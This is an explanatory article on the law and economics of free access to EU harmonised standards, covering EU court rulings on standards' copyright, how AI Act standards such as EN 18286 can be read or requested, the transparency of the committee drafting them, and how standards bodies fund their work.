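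The two groups used Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law, which doesn't require people to say why they want a document. Under Article 4(2), though, an institution must refuse if disclosure would undermine somebody's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". The groups could therefore win by showing either that CEN had no copyright to protect or that the public interest outweighed it.

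The Commission refused because of CEN's copyright, as Kanevskaia recounts in *Is it really all about the money*, a case note on the dispute. The groups challenged the refusal in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, citing *James Elliott* to argue that a text which is part of the law must be free to everyone. They lost in July 2021. The General Court found that the Commission had enough evidence of copyright and did not need to investigate further. It accepted that free copies would hurt the sales that fund CEN and its members. It also found the groups' public interest arguments too general and gave more weight to keeping the European standards system working.

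On appeal, the case went to the Court of Justice. Before the judges decide an important case, an advocate general gives them an independent opinion, which they do not have to follow. In June 2023 Advocate General Laila Medina proposed going further than the groups needed, arguing that harmonised standards could not benefit from copyright because they were part of EU law and the law has to be open to the people it affects. She thought that even if copyright did exist in them, free access to the law should take precedence.

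The Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges that hears the most important cases, gave judgment on 5 March 2024. Starting with the public interest, it repeated that cited harmonised standards are part of EU law. It then reasoned that although compliance with such standards is generally voluntary, a company may find it difficult or even impossible to prove conformity in another way, such as by paying for an expert opinion, because of the cost and paperwork. Someone who wants to contest the presumption of conformity faces similar difficulty, because they have to show either that the product falls short of the standard or that the standard itself is deficient. One of the four standards was mandatory, because EU chemicals law requires companies to use the nickel method.

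The Court then turned to the rule of law, a founding value of the EU under Article 2 of its main treaty. It held that people must be able to find out their rights and obligations, and that free access must let those a law protects check whether others are obeying it. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the judges based their finding of an overriding public interest on legal certainty, the rule of law and openness. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal.

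That was enough to decide the appeal, so the Court said it did not need to examine the other ground, on copyright. It neither adopted nor rejected Medina's view of copyright.

### A copyright of uncertain value

CEN and CENELEC published a statement the same day titled *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). They pointed out that the Court had not followed Medina, and that Regulation 1049/2001 leaves copyright rules in place for documents that an institution releases. A person who gets a standard from the Commission may therefore still be unable to reproduce or reuse it.

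The second point is correct, since it is stated in Article 16 of the regulation, which the Court did not change. The headline is overstated, however, because copyright was in question. It was one of the two grounds of appeal, but the Court did not need to rule on it. A judge in a later case could therefore agree with Medina without contradicting the 2024 judgment.

The judgment annuls one refusal to release four documents. It does not order a wider reform, and it does not require CEN to stop selling standards or the Commission to print them in the Official Journal. Euronews (2024) reported that the winning side's lawyers nevertheless believed the outcome "will require a full reset of the European Standardisation System", because the Commission would have to give out harmonised standards free of charge.

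The Court's reasoning supports their prediction better than its order alone does, because almost none of that reasoning is specific to toys. The same arguments apply to every harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, and anyone living in the EU can request access. A publisher whose customers can all get the same text for free has a much weaker business, even if it keeps its copyright. How much weaker depends on how easy the free copy is to get and use, which the Court left largely open. Verfassungsblog asked at the time whether free access meant full publication in the Official Journal or only a right to request documents, and whether the standards were still subject to copyright.

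The second question matters most for the volunteer who wants to build an open-source compliance checker. She can ask the Commission for EN 18286, but if she prints its clauses next to her code, CEN and CENELEC's members might sue her for infringement in a national court. That court could then ask the Court of Justice whether any copyright exists. Until there is an answer, printing the clauses carries a legal risk that the two founders don't face, because they only want to read the text. EU legislators could also settle the matter through the reform that the Commission proposed in 2026.

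### International standards and the cigarette case

The 2024 judgment concerned European standards published by CEN. In 2026, the Grand Chamber considered a similar question about ISO standards named in an EU directive.

The directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by certain ISO methods. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking thought these methods understated the emissions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that a smoker covers part of the filter while smoking, and that a Dutch court had found the ISO method did not take enough account of this. In 2018 the foundation asked the Dutch product safety authority to check that filter cigarettes complied with the caps. The authority refused, and the dispute reached the Court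 of Justice twice.

In 2022 the Court held that ISO standards the EU had not published could bind cigarette companies with access to them, but not the general public. The foundation had seen the standards by then, so the Dutch judges hearing the appeal asked whether it could still reject the ISO methods on the ground that they had never appeared in the Official Journal.

The Court ruled on 21 April 2026 that, because the foundation had read the official text and could rely on it in court, it had to accept the methods in that text when it asked judges to find that cigarettes broke the limits. The foundation therefore lost the point it cared about. With free access, it could see exactly how the laboratories measure smoke, but it had no right to a better test.

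The ruling was nonetheless a large step for access. If EU law makes an ISO standard mandatory, access to it must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The Official Journal's notice of *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) shows that these words are in the formal ruling, not only in the reasoning. According to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the public interest in disclosing such a standard must prevail over the intellectual property rights of the body that wrote it. The EU must pay for creating this access.

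CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirming the current approach. They said that the Court had once again not ruled on whether copyright exists, and that it "leaves untouched the protection that copyright ensures". They are right on the first point, and the Court even accepted in its press release that ISO standards may be "protected by intellectual property rights". But the judgment does limit that protection, because copyright must now give way whenever someone asks for a copy. The two organisations also described the case as one about harmonised standards, but the ISO methods had become binding because the directive named them.

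The case is of limited use for AI standards because the Court was speaking of standards that EU law makes mandatory, and most harmonised standards are voluntary. The 2024 judgment found an overriding public interest in both kinds, so a later court would probably apply the same conditions of access to both, but the Court hasn't said so yet.

### ISO and IEC against the Commission

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, IEC, had already gone to court over the release of their texts. On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to grant several access requests for international standards. ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul that decision in December, in a case numbered T-631/24. The Official Journal's notice of *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025) lists three grounds, which lawyers call pleas:

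- The Commission misapplied the access regulation. The 2024 judgment covered only harmonised standards, ISO and IEC argue, and the Commission never assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in releasing international ones. It also ignored the EU's obligations under World Trade Organization agreements and the damage to international relations.
- The Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, which they say breaches the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also went further than necessary by offering the standards to any requester in the world, including people whom EU law does not cover.
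- The Commission broke procedural rules because it failed to consult ISO and IEC and skipped the assessments it should have made.

No ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending.

The cigarette judgment has weakened the first plea. In 2024, ISO and IEC could say that no court had ever found an overriding public interest in disclosing an international standard. The Grand Chamber has now found such an interest, at least where EU law makes the standard mandatory. If an ISO text instead becomes a harmonised standard, the 2024 judgment, on an ordinary reading, applies to it regardless of who wrote it. ISO and IEC therefore have a good argument mainly for texts that are neither mandatory nor cited.

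Their argument about international relations is legally stronger than it looks. An overriding public interest can defeat the exception for commercial interests, but not the one for international relations in Article 4(1). If disclosure would undermine the EU's relations with other countries, the Commission would have to refuse it, however useful the document was to the public. The argument is still difficult to make because judges usually give EU institutions wide discretion in assessing such harm, and here the Commission had decided to release the documents.

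The claim for compensation seems the most likely to succeed. The Court said in April that the EU must pay for creating access, but it did not say whether that includes lost sales. As with the American argument about takings, winning would not necessarily keep the texts behind a paywall.

The case matters for AI because JTC 21, the committee drafting standards to support the AI Act, can adopt an ISO text in full. IPKat's *Harmonized technical standards under EU copyright* (2024) notes that international standards sometimes become harmonised ones in this way. The European version may then be almost word for word the same as the ISO standard sold worldwide, so free access in the EU could affect sales elsewhere.

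If the General Court ruled that such texts still belong to ISO and IEC, a robustness standard taken from ISO might not be free on request, while EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote for the Act, would be. The founders would need both for the same product, and their right to read each would depend on which committee had drafted it. A ruling the other way might make ISO and IEC more reluctant to let Europe adopt their texts, and JTC 21 would then have to write more of its own, which takes time.

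### Which AI documents the rulings cover

Article 40 of the AI Act relies on the same presumption of conformity as the laws on toys and building materials. By the reasoning of *James Elliott*, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it in October 2026. The founders can therefore ask the Commission for the whole text, as can the journalist, a trade union or a job applicant whom the software rejected. The Commission would struggle to find a lawful reason to refuse.

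They would have had a much weaker case in August, when the Commission had not yet cited the standard. The Court's argument is based on a text's legal effects, so it does not apply to an adopted standard awaiting citation, still less to a draft such as prEN 18283 on bias. Regulation 1049/2001 also gives some protection from disclosure to documents on which an institution has yet to decide. People can still ask for these texts, but they would have to make their own case for disclosure. A charity that thinks a standard is too weak would want to read the final text before the Commission approves it, but would have a firm right to see it only afterwards.

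The public has a weaker case for free access to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that many companies already buy. The AI Act does not require anyone to follow it, and the Commission has not cited it as a harmonised standard. The cigarette judgment doesn't help, because it covers ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory. The same applies to ISO and IEC's technical report on measuring bias. Both documents may help readers understand AI testing, but the Court did not base its order for access on usefulness.

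It is less clear what happens when a cited standard refers to another document. For the stone in Dublin, EN 13242 set categories for sulphur content but required laboratories to measure the sulphur according to a separate standard, EN 1744-1, which CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission. A person with a free copy of only EN 13242 would know the limit but not how to test for it.

There is a reasonable argument that free access should extend to the second document. If a company has to use a particular method to earn the presumption, nobody can check whether it has earned it without reading the method. In the cigarette case, too, the directive set the emission limits and the ISO standards set out the methods, and the Court insisted on access to the methods so that the foundation could check compliance. But the directive itself named those standards. In *James Elliott* the Court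 relied on the Commission's request for the standard, its supervision and its publication of the reference, and at least the request was missing for EN 1744-1. A court could reasonably rule either way, and until one does, the Commission would probably have grounds to refuse a request for access.

This gap may matter more for AI than for crushed stone. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 left providers to write their own tests. If later AI standards prescribe particular measurements, they may well refer to ISO documents for the methods. Readers could then see the testing requirement for free but would have to buy the test method. The Commission could avoid this by asking for standards that contain their methods in full, or by citing the ISO documents as well.

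Regulation 1049/2001 covers only documents that EU institutions hold, so it gives nobody a right to test items such as the 300 prompts on a private laboratory's server. If the Commission held a secret test set, a person could request it, but the regulation has an exception to protect inspections, investigations and audits, and a list of prompts about poisons might also fall under the exception for public security. An overriding public interest in disclosure would be hard to show, since publishing the prompts could spoil a test that protects the public. As under the American rulings, prompts printed in an annex would be less protected, because a request for the cited standard would presumably cover the annex too.

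Article 41 of the Act offers a way around much of this. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission write "common specifications" under certain conditions, for instance if the standards bodies turn down a request, miss the deadline or produce standards that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. The Commission adopts them as legal acts, so it has to publish them in the Official Journal, where anyone can read them for free.

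A common specification could refer to an ISO standard instead of spelling out a method, much as the tobacco directive does. The difference is that the ISO text would not be strictly mandatory, because a provider may depart from a common specification if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Providers would still be under considerable pressure to follow the ISO text, and it would be odd for the EU to choose Article 41, write the rules itself and then leave the public to buy part of them.

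### Fundamental rights and voluntary standards

Some of the choices in AI standards are not very technical. A toy standard may limit how much of a chemical can leak from a balloon, and a chemist can say a good deal about what amount is safe. But a standard on bias affects how an employer's software treats men and women, and as the example of the blue and red shoes showed, a tool can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. No measurement can show which test is right. People affected by such a choice have a strong claim to see how a committee handled it. They also need to read the standard before they can tell the Commission that it deals too weakly with fundamental rights, which is one of the triggers in Article 41.

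The usual reply is that harmonised standards are voluntary. The rights are in the AI Act and the Charter, which everyone can read for free, and a company that dislikes the committee's approach to fairness may use another if it proves that this approach also meets the Act. On this view, a standard is one accepted way of respecting people's rights and does not define those rights.

The argument that companies are free to use another method has already failed as a reason not to give people a copy of a standard. The Court of Justice considered it in a 2016 case about stone and a 2024 case about toys, and both times it looked at how the standard affects those who follow it or want to challenge it. That freedom also doesn't help a job applicant. She doesn't choose which standard the software company follows, and if it follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal, the presumption that its software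 complies with the law works against her.

The reply is stronger against Medina's claim that nobody can own a harmonised standard. A standard that companies may lawfully ignore is less like a statute than one they must obey, and letting its publisher keep the copyright seems easier to defend if everyone can at least read it.

The argument from fundamental rights may matter most to the question of whether access on request is enough. A manufacturer of chemistry sets knows which standards apply to it and can ask for them by number, but a rejected applicant may not know that software sorted her application, or which standard the software's makers relied on. She is much more likely to find a standard that the EU has published, or to read about it in a newspaper, than to request a document she has never heard of.

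## How free access to European standards works in practice

Since the 2024 judgment, people have had two ways to read a harmonised standard for free. Some national standards bodies show a selection on their websites, and anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a standard that isn't there. The websites are quicker, but readers can't keep a copy.

The selection of free standards can be small. CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. Only 3,614 of these were harmonised, so the judgment did not affect about six-sevenths of them. DIN, the German standards body, offered 446 of the harmonised standards free, or about one in eight.

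According to the consultancy Mesopartner, Slovenia's standards body, SIST, has offered all European harmonised standards free since January 2025, with funding from the economy ministry. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and someone who checks only the German website may miss a text that is free on the Slovenian one.

### Asking for EN 18286

The two founders would start at the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page, which leads to lists of the standards cited in the Official Journal. They should easily learn that EN 18286 is among them, since the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The lists contain only references, so the founders then need a national portal for the texts.

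To use Norway's portal, the Digital Reading Room for Standards, the founders have to register with their names and email addresses and accept Standard Online's *Terms and conditions for read-only access to specific harmonized European standards*. Access is "for direct information of the registered user only". They may read the text on screen but may not download, print, copy or pass it on unless the law allows it, for instance through a copyright exception. They also agree that Standard Online may email them about the standards they open, and that a court in Oslo will hear any dispute.

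The Swedish version, SIS's *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards*, and the disclaimer on NBN's Belgian portal use almost the same wording, so the founders would gain little by looking for better terms in another country.

The founders might still have to look elsewhere for the standard. The Norwegian and Swedish portals offer only "specific" harmonised standards, and the 2024 judgment gives nobody a right to demand more from them, because it dealt with the Commission's duties, not those of national standards bodies. If SIST keeps to its policy, EN 18286 should be free in Slovenia now that the Commission has cited it. Otherwise, the founders can write to the Commission.

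A request takes a few minutes to make, since the founders only have to name the document. Under Regulation 1049/2001 the Commission has 15 working days from registering the request, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the founders can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the Ombudsman or go to the General Court. Replies can take longer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, asked for documents about the drafting of AI standards on 12 May 2025 and got its reply on 28 August, according to the Commission's account.

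If the founders' request succeeds, they should be able to get their own copy of the standard instead of having to read it on a portal. Article 10 of the regulation lets applicants choose between consulting a document on the spot and receiving a copy, including an electronic one if it exists. The Commission may instead tell applicants where to find a document only if it has already released the document itself and they can easily access it. A national standards body's portal doesn't meet that condition, so if the Commission sent the founders a link to one, they could insist on a copy.

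DIN interprets "access" more narrowly, as reading online, and charges for a licence to download or print, as KAN reports. DIN can reasonably set that rule for its own website, which the regulation doesn't govern. But that interpretation is hard to reconcile with Article 10 when applied to what the Commission owes an applicant.

This procedure suits people who want one or two documents and know the document numbers. After winning its case over four standards, Public.Resource.Org requested every harmonised standard in force. When a request covers a very large number of documents, the regulation lets the institution negotiate a fair solution informally with the applicant, so the applicant may not receive everything requested. A bulk set also goes out of date quickly. The Commission decided on Public.Resource.Org's request in March 2025, nineteen months before it cited EN 18286, the first AI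 Act standard, so even a complete set from that date would lack that standard.

### What readers can't do with a read-only text

Reading on screen would meet most of the founders' needs. They could work through the clauses and write their own notes, although any colleague who wanted to check a clause would have to register too. But they couldn't count on having the portal for years, because the Norwegian terms warn that the legal frameworks behind it "can change" and that this may affect access. Other people need to use standards in ways that the portals rule out or make awkward.

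Suppose a rejected job applicant sues the company that used the founders' software, and her lawyer wants to show the judge a clause of EN 18286. The lawyer would have to retype the clause or photograph a screen, and the other side could dispute whether the copy was accurate and complete. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the portal's ban on copying, because EU law allows member states to make a copyright exception for court proceedings, and the portal's terms permit any copying that the law authorises.

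She would also need the version that applied when the software rejected her client, possibly two or three years before the hearing. The Norwegian terms contain no commitment to keep old versions online. The American website UpCodes does keep them, which was one reason it won its fair use ruling.

Blind readers have reasonably good legal rights but may still be unable to read a standard. An EU directive from 2017 lets people with visual impairments make accessible copies of works they can lawfully use, though this helps little if they can't get the file. Regulation 1049/2001 requires institutions to respect an applicant's preference for a format such as Braille, if that version exists. The Norwegian portal shows standards as web pages or PDFs. Screen readers, which turn text into speech, usually work well with web pages but poorly with PDFs that consist of scanned images or block access to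 their text.

Translation raises a similar problem. CEN publishes its standards in English, French and German, and its members decide whether to translate them further. Once the Commission had cited the final version of the draft standard on bias, a Bulgarian trade union that wanted to explain it to its members might find only an English text. Pasting the text into translation software means copying it, and publishing the translation would normally need the copyright owner's permission. The shortage of translations could get worse. Ashton's *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants to remove the translation periods from the drafting process to save time. Faster standards would help the founders, who are waiting for several, but people who don't read English would be somewhat worse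 off.

The volunteer with the open-source compliance checker is the worst off, because the portal terms forbid her to copy the clauses or share them with others. She could cite clause numbers and restate each requirement in her own words, since copyright doesn't protect the requirement itself. That would take a lot of work, and even a small error, such as turning "shall document and justify" into "should document", changes what a company has to do. Her users would have to register at a portal to check her wording against the standard.

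The terms also reserve all rights over text and data mining, the use of software to extract information from large amounts of text. Under a 2019 EU copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a text may mine it unless the owner has reserved that right, but research organisations may mine it for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. A university team could therefore argue that the reservation doesn't stop it from comparing, for example, successive versions of EN 18286 to see which duties the committee weakened. The volunteer and the founders couldn't make that argument. The university team would still have to extract the text from a viewer designed to prevent copying, and it could publish its findings and some quotations but not the two versions side by side.

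Standards bodies have a commercial reason to keep these restrictions. DIN's licensing arm told KAN that many companies want to feed standards into their own AI systems, and it is developing an assistant, based on Google's Gemini, that answers questions and points to the relevant clauses. The terms of free access exclude the kind of use that DIN hopes to sell. That may be a sensible way to fund standards, but it makes standards bodies unlikely to add downloads or machine-readable files to the free portals voluntarily.

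### Who writes the AI standards

Even a complete and searchable copy of a standard wouldn't tell a reader who had argued for its contents. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the drafting of AI standards was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards;
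- make consultants on the committee declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- publish minutes and working documents;
- improve the balance between the interests represented.

Citing the rulings about stone and toys, the group argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the principles of openness that apply to law-making should also apply to writing them. This goes well beyond the Court's finding that people must be able to read the rules that affect them, because it would also give them a right to follow a private committee's discussions. The group's better argument is that the Commission requests, monitors and approves these standards, so it could require more openness.

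In May 2025 the group used the access law to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The request failed, and the group did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the role the Commission described to the Ombudsman after the inquiry opened in September 2025. The Commission followed JTC 21 closely enough that it could surely ask for a list of the committee's members. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. That unit took part in plenary and working group meetings. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act.

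The Commission argues in its defence that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. It says it may check that a standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law, but may not interfere in the technical content. It adds that if the European Parliament or a member state objects to a standard after it is cited, the Commission can withdraw the reference. These are safeguards against a bad text, but they don't reveal whether the person who proposed a clause worked for a company that benefits from it.

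Standards bodies have reasons to keep some of the process private. Experts may concede a point more readily if their employers' customers won't read about it, and publishing every working document would give away much of the text that the bodies intend to sell. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a list of the experts' names and employers.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to take up transparency with the organisations that develop the AI standards, rather than leave it to them. Her requests are not binding, so much depends on what the Commission is willing to demand of CEN and CENELEC.

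In the meantime, outsiders can ask for the standards bodies' progress reports. The Commission's request for AI standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report to it every six months, including on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of small businesses and civil society. A journalist can request these reports from the Commission in the same way as the founders would request EN 18286. But the standards bodies write the reports themselves, so the reports are unlikely to be very critical of their work.

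### The proposal for a new regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The proposal covers the drafting of standards and the finished texts. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of all stakeholders involved in developing each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek organisation for open technologies. This would meet much of Corporate Europe Observatory's first demand but might not meet the second, because a list could name a consultancy without naming the client who pays it.

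EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that, for finished standards, the Commission wants to write the Court's rulings into law and create dedicated repositories with free access to "standards developed under EU law". These are intended for readers including businesses, public authorities, civil society and citizens. The main benefit would be that readers no longer had to write an access request or know which of 34 countries' portals to try.

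A repository would help the volunteer less if it had the same terms of use as the portals. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that according to the Court "standards should be public, free, and accessible". The quote comes from notes published by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. His summary of the case law is too broad, because the Court has spoken only of harmonised standards and of those that EU law makes mandatory. It also leaves open whether the volunteer could copy a standard, since a text that anyone can read but nobody can copy is arguably public, free and accessible. CEN and CENELEC maintain that the rulings leave their copyright intact, so they will presumably want the repositories to be read-only.

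Money is another difficulty. In the April 2026 cigarette case, the Court said that the EU must pay for creating access, which should cover at least the website. Hosting a few thousand documents is cheap, but lost sales could cost more. Ashton reports that BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, argued before the proposal came out that the new regulation must provide a legal basis for compensation if standards become free. DIN's licensing arm says it has not lost money so far, partly because the form of access is limited, so a repository that allowed downloads would probably strengthen the claim for compensation.

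Groups representing small firms were unenthusiastic about the part of the proposal that would make standards free, even though small firms seem the obvious beneficiaries. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation warned that free availability "will generate additional costs for parts of the system". They don't want those costs to reduce the money that helps experts from small firms sit on technical committees. They also asked the EU to keep financing stakeholder organisations, and a body like Small Business Standards has a direct interest in that funding. A two-person company that will never send anyone to a committee might well prefer free access to the standards.

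Their concern is still fair. If the EU paid for the repositories by cutting support for these experts, small firms could read the standards more easily but would have less say in what the standards require. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with the other two groups on 3 December, again welcomed the proposal's aims and called for stronger representation of small businesses.

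OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, was more supportive. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) called the proposal a step in the right direction and listed access to harmonised standards among the problems of the current system, along with its effect on the use of international standards in EU rules. The proposal would also let the Commission request standards from organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ considers this perhaps the proposal's most important change, because many important computing standards come from such organisations. Some of them, including the bodies behind the main internet and web standards, already publish everything for free. If the Commission asked one of these for an AI test method, it could avoid most of the argument about paywalls. The small-business groups fear that relying on more organisations would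 fragment the system.

ISO and IEC texts are the hardest case for the repositories. Ashton reports that BusinessEurope and Orgalim were already worried about how free access would affect copyrighted international standards. The phrase "standards developed under EU law" doesn't make clear whether these texts are included. When JTC 21 adopts an ISO standard to meet a Commission request, one could say that the European version was developed under EU law, or that an ISO committee developed the standard and Europe only adopted it. Legislators could remove the doubt by making citation in the Official Journal the test, whoever wrote the text. ISO and IEC would then probably press for payment.

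Common specifications, which the Commission publishes as law, could avoid this problem. But the proposal treats them as a fallback for when the standards bodies don't deliver standards, and both the small-business groups and ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ want them kept as a last resort. They worry that a second system would develop alongside the first, with less input from industry.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal and can change any of this. Agreeing on an EU law of this size often takes a year or more, and the repositories would then have to be built. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take full effect in 2028, so the founders may well have to prepare their compliance file using the portals, requests to the Commission and paid copies.

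## What the accounts of standards bodies show about paying for free standards

If the founders buy EN 18286, they will probably pay between €50 and €200, the range that Harmes-Liedtke's *Free Access to Harmonised Standards* gives for a typical European standard. The money goes to the standards body that sells the copy, and none of it goes to the experts who wrote the text. Standards bodies argue that they couldn't organise the work without this income. Their accounts allow a rough check of this argument, although they rarely show how much income comes from any particular kind of standard.

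### What a standard costs to make

The standards body does not pay for most of the labour. DIN reports that it works with about 37,500 outside experts and has about 590 staff. The experts' employers pay them for their time on committees. The staff prepare and run the meetings, revise and circulate drafts, translate European and international standards into German, and check whether older standards are up to date. DIN also budgets for travel, for tests that several laboratories run to compare their results, and for its memberships of CEN and ISO.

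DIN's audited accounts, *Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025 und Bestätigungsvermerk des Abschlussprüfers*, show operating costs of about €100 million in 2025, including €52 million for staff. DIN's *Das Geschäftsjahr 2023* reports 1,723 new standards and 121 new specifications, a simpler kind of document, in 2023. If DIN published about as many in 2025, it spent roughly €54,000 on each. This average is crude because the €100 million also covers buildings and commercial services, and many of the documents are German versions of European or international texts.

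The experts' time is probably worth more than all of this. DIN took in about €97.5 million in 2025, or €2,600 per outside expert. If a day of an expert's time costs the employer €500, employers contribute more than DIN's entire income when the average expert gives six days a year.

Employers also pay in cash. Since January 2025, DIN has charged a basic fee of €1,320 plus VAT, which covers up to two committee seats. The fee supports only German work. DIN seeks separate contracts or grants for the European and international committee secretariats it runs, under the model in its *Anpassung der Finanzierung* (2024). In a newsletter, DIN's information technology committee (2024) asked readers to help fund its many information security secretariats. It added that DIN would still cover by far the largest part of the costs, partly from selling standards.

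### How much comes from selling documents

ISO publishes the clearest figures. *Shaping the future through standards*, its report on 2024, shows total revenue of 49.9 million Swiss francs. ISO earned 7.0 million of that from selling standards directly and 14.9 million from royalties paid by national bodies that sell them, together 44% of revenue. Another 45% came from membership fees, which national bodies pay partly out of their own sales of standards, so more than 44% of ISO's revenue depends on readers paying for standards.

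DIN's accounts do not list document sales separately. In 2023 its income was €95.7 million, of which it classed €56.2 million, or 59%, as its "own income". That category also includes other services, interest and rent, so sales of standards brought in less than 59% of the total. The other 41% came from membership fees and from project money paid by companies and public authorities.

BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* shows revenue of £748.9 million. BSI, the British standards body, certifies more than 20,000 clients to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, and also sells training, product testing and advice. It funds its standards work from these businesses and from document sales. According to KAN, BSI and its French and Spanish counterparts now get little of their income from selling documents. ASTM, by contrast, gets about 70% of its revenue from standards sales.

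The share of income that comes from selling standards depends mostly on what else a body sells. Small bodies with no certification business probably have the most to lose from free access. Harmes-Liedtke writes that sales make up a very large share of operating income for some of them, particularly in Central and Eastern Europe, and that free access without replacement funding could threaten their existence. He gives no figures for any of them, although they have the strongest case for compensation.

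*Is it really all about the money* cites an estimate that CEN gets only about 4.6% of its financing from selling harmonised standards. But the same case note explains that CEN's national members sell the standards and set the prices. The low figure for CEN's Brussels office therefore offers little reassurance about how much members such as DIN or Slovenia's SIST would lose if standards were free.

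### Other ways to pay for standards

Selling documents already works for DIN and ASTM, and it lets a body spread the cost of a standard over many years of buyers. But some people who need the text won't pay for it, and the habit of paying may be fading. DIN Media, DIN's sales arm, told KAN that customers increasingly don't expect to pay for standards, and that selling them is no longer viable as the main business.

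ETSI gives its standards away and charges its members high fees instead. *Is it really all about the money* warns that raising membership fees at other standards bodies could discourage non-commercial groups, which are already scarce on European committees. In Bulgaria, for example, the best-known consumer organisation turned down membership of the national standards body for lack of money, according to CEN's 2025 report to the European Commission.

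The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, also publishes everything free, but charges no membership fees. It relies on conference fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that gets most of its income from .org web addresses. Few other standards bodies have income from domain names.

Certification and training support BSI and AFNOR, the French body. DIN has stayed out of certification because it thinks the business would endanger its role as a neutral moderator. The worry is reasonable, since a body that sells audits earns more when companies need an auditor. Income from certification and training also rises and falls with the market. BSI's revenue fell by 1% in 2025 as demand for training and consulting weakened and a boost from new EU rules on medical devices faded.

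A standards body can also earn money from certification that others carry out. GlobalG.A.P., a private scheme for farm produce, publishes its standards free and charges the certification bodies and the certified producers. ISO could in principle do the same with ISO/IEC 42001, so that companies wanting a certificate for managing AI well would pay for everyone else's copy. But Harmes-Liedtke points out that the model fails where manufacturers are allowed to assess themselves. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems can do so, including the founders, who may never deal with a certifier.

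Public money pays for NIST's documents in the United States, and since 2025 it has paid for free harmonised standards in Slovenia. France and the Netherlands have paid for the public to read some standards that their national laws refer to. Harmes-Liedtke worries that a state which pays may want more say over the content. This has already happened to an AI document. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. But NIST is a government agency, and a ministry that buys the public the right to read a finished standard has much less control over the next one.

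Sponsors can also pay to make particular standards free. IEEE's GET Program offers selected standards as free downloads this way, and DIN has similar arrangements with ministries and industry associations that want a standard to spread. Sponsors choose the standards that matter to them. An association of software firms might pay to open a standard on quality management, but it is harder to think of anyone who would sponsor a standard on bias so that rejected job applicants could read it.

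The remaining option is to let people read the text for free and charge for software built on it. DIN plans to do this, and UpCodes already does it with other people's standards. This model needs a lot of investment before it earns anything. IEC had record spending in 2025, which it attributed mainly to investments in IT and digital transformation. The model also gives a standards body a reason to oppose free reuse, because the volunteer's open-source compliance checker would compete with the software whose sales are meant to fund the free text.

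### Do sales keep standards independent?

DIN Media's *Who sets the prices for DIN Standards?* presents charging readers as a matter of fairness, because everyone who applies standards and profits from them helps pay for their production. I think the best argument for charging is the political one, which is about control.

A standards body with tens of thousands of customers depends little on any one of them. If a DIN committee adopts a clause on bias that a large software company dislikes, the company may stop buying standards, and DIN loses a small amount of money. If that company paid a tenth of DIN's budget, or a ministry paid half, DIN's management would have to consider what that funder wanted.

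This argument works well for the secretariat but less well for the text of the standards, because experts draft the clauses and their employers decide whom to send. Buying a copy doesn't give the founders a vote. The system already charges readers, yet Corporate Europe Observatory complains that a few large companies dominate the AI committee.

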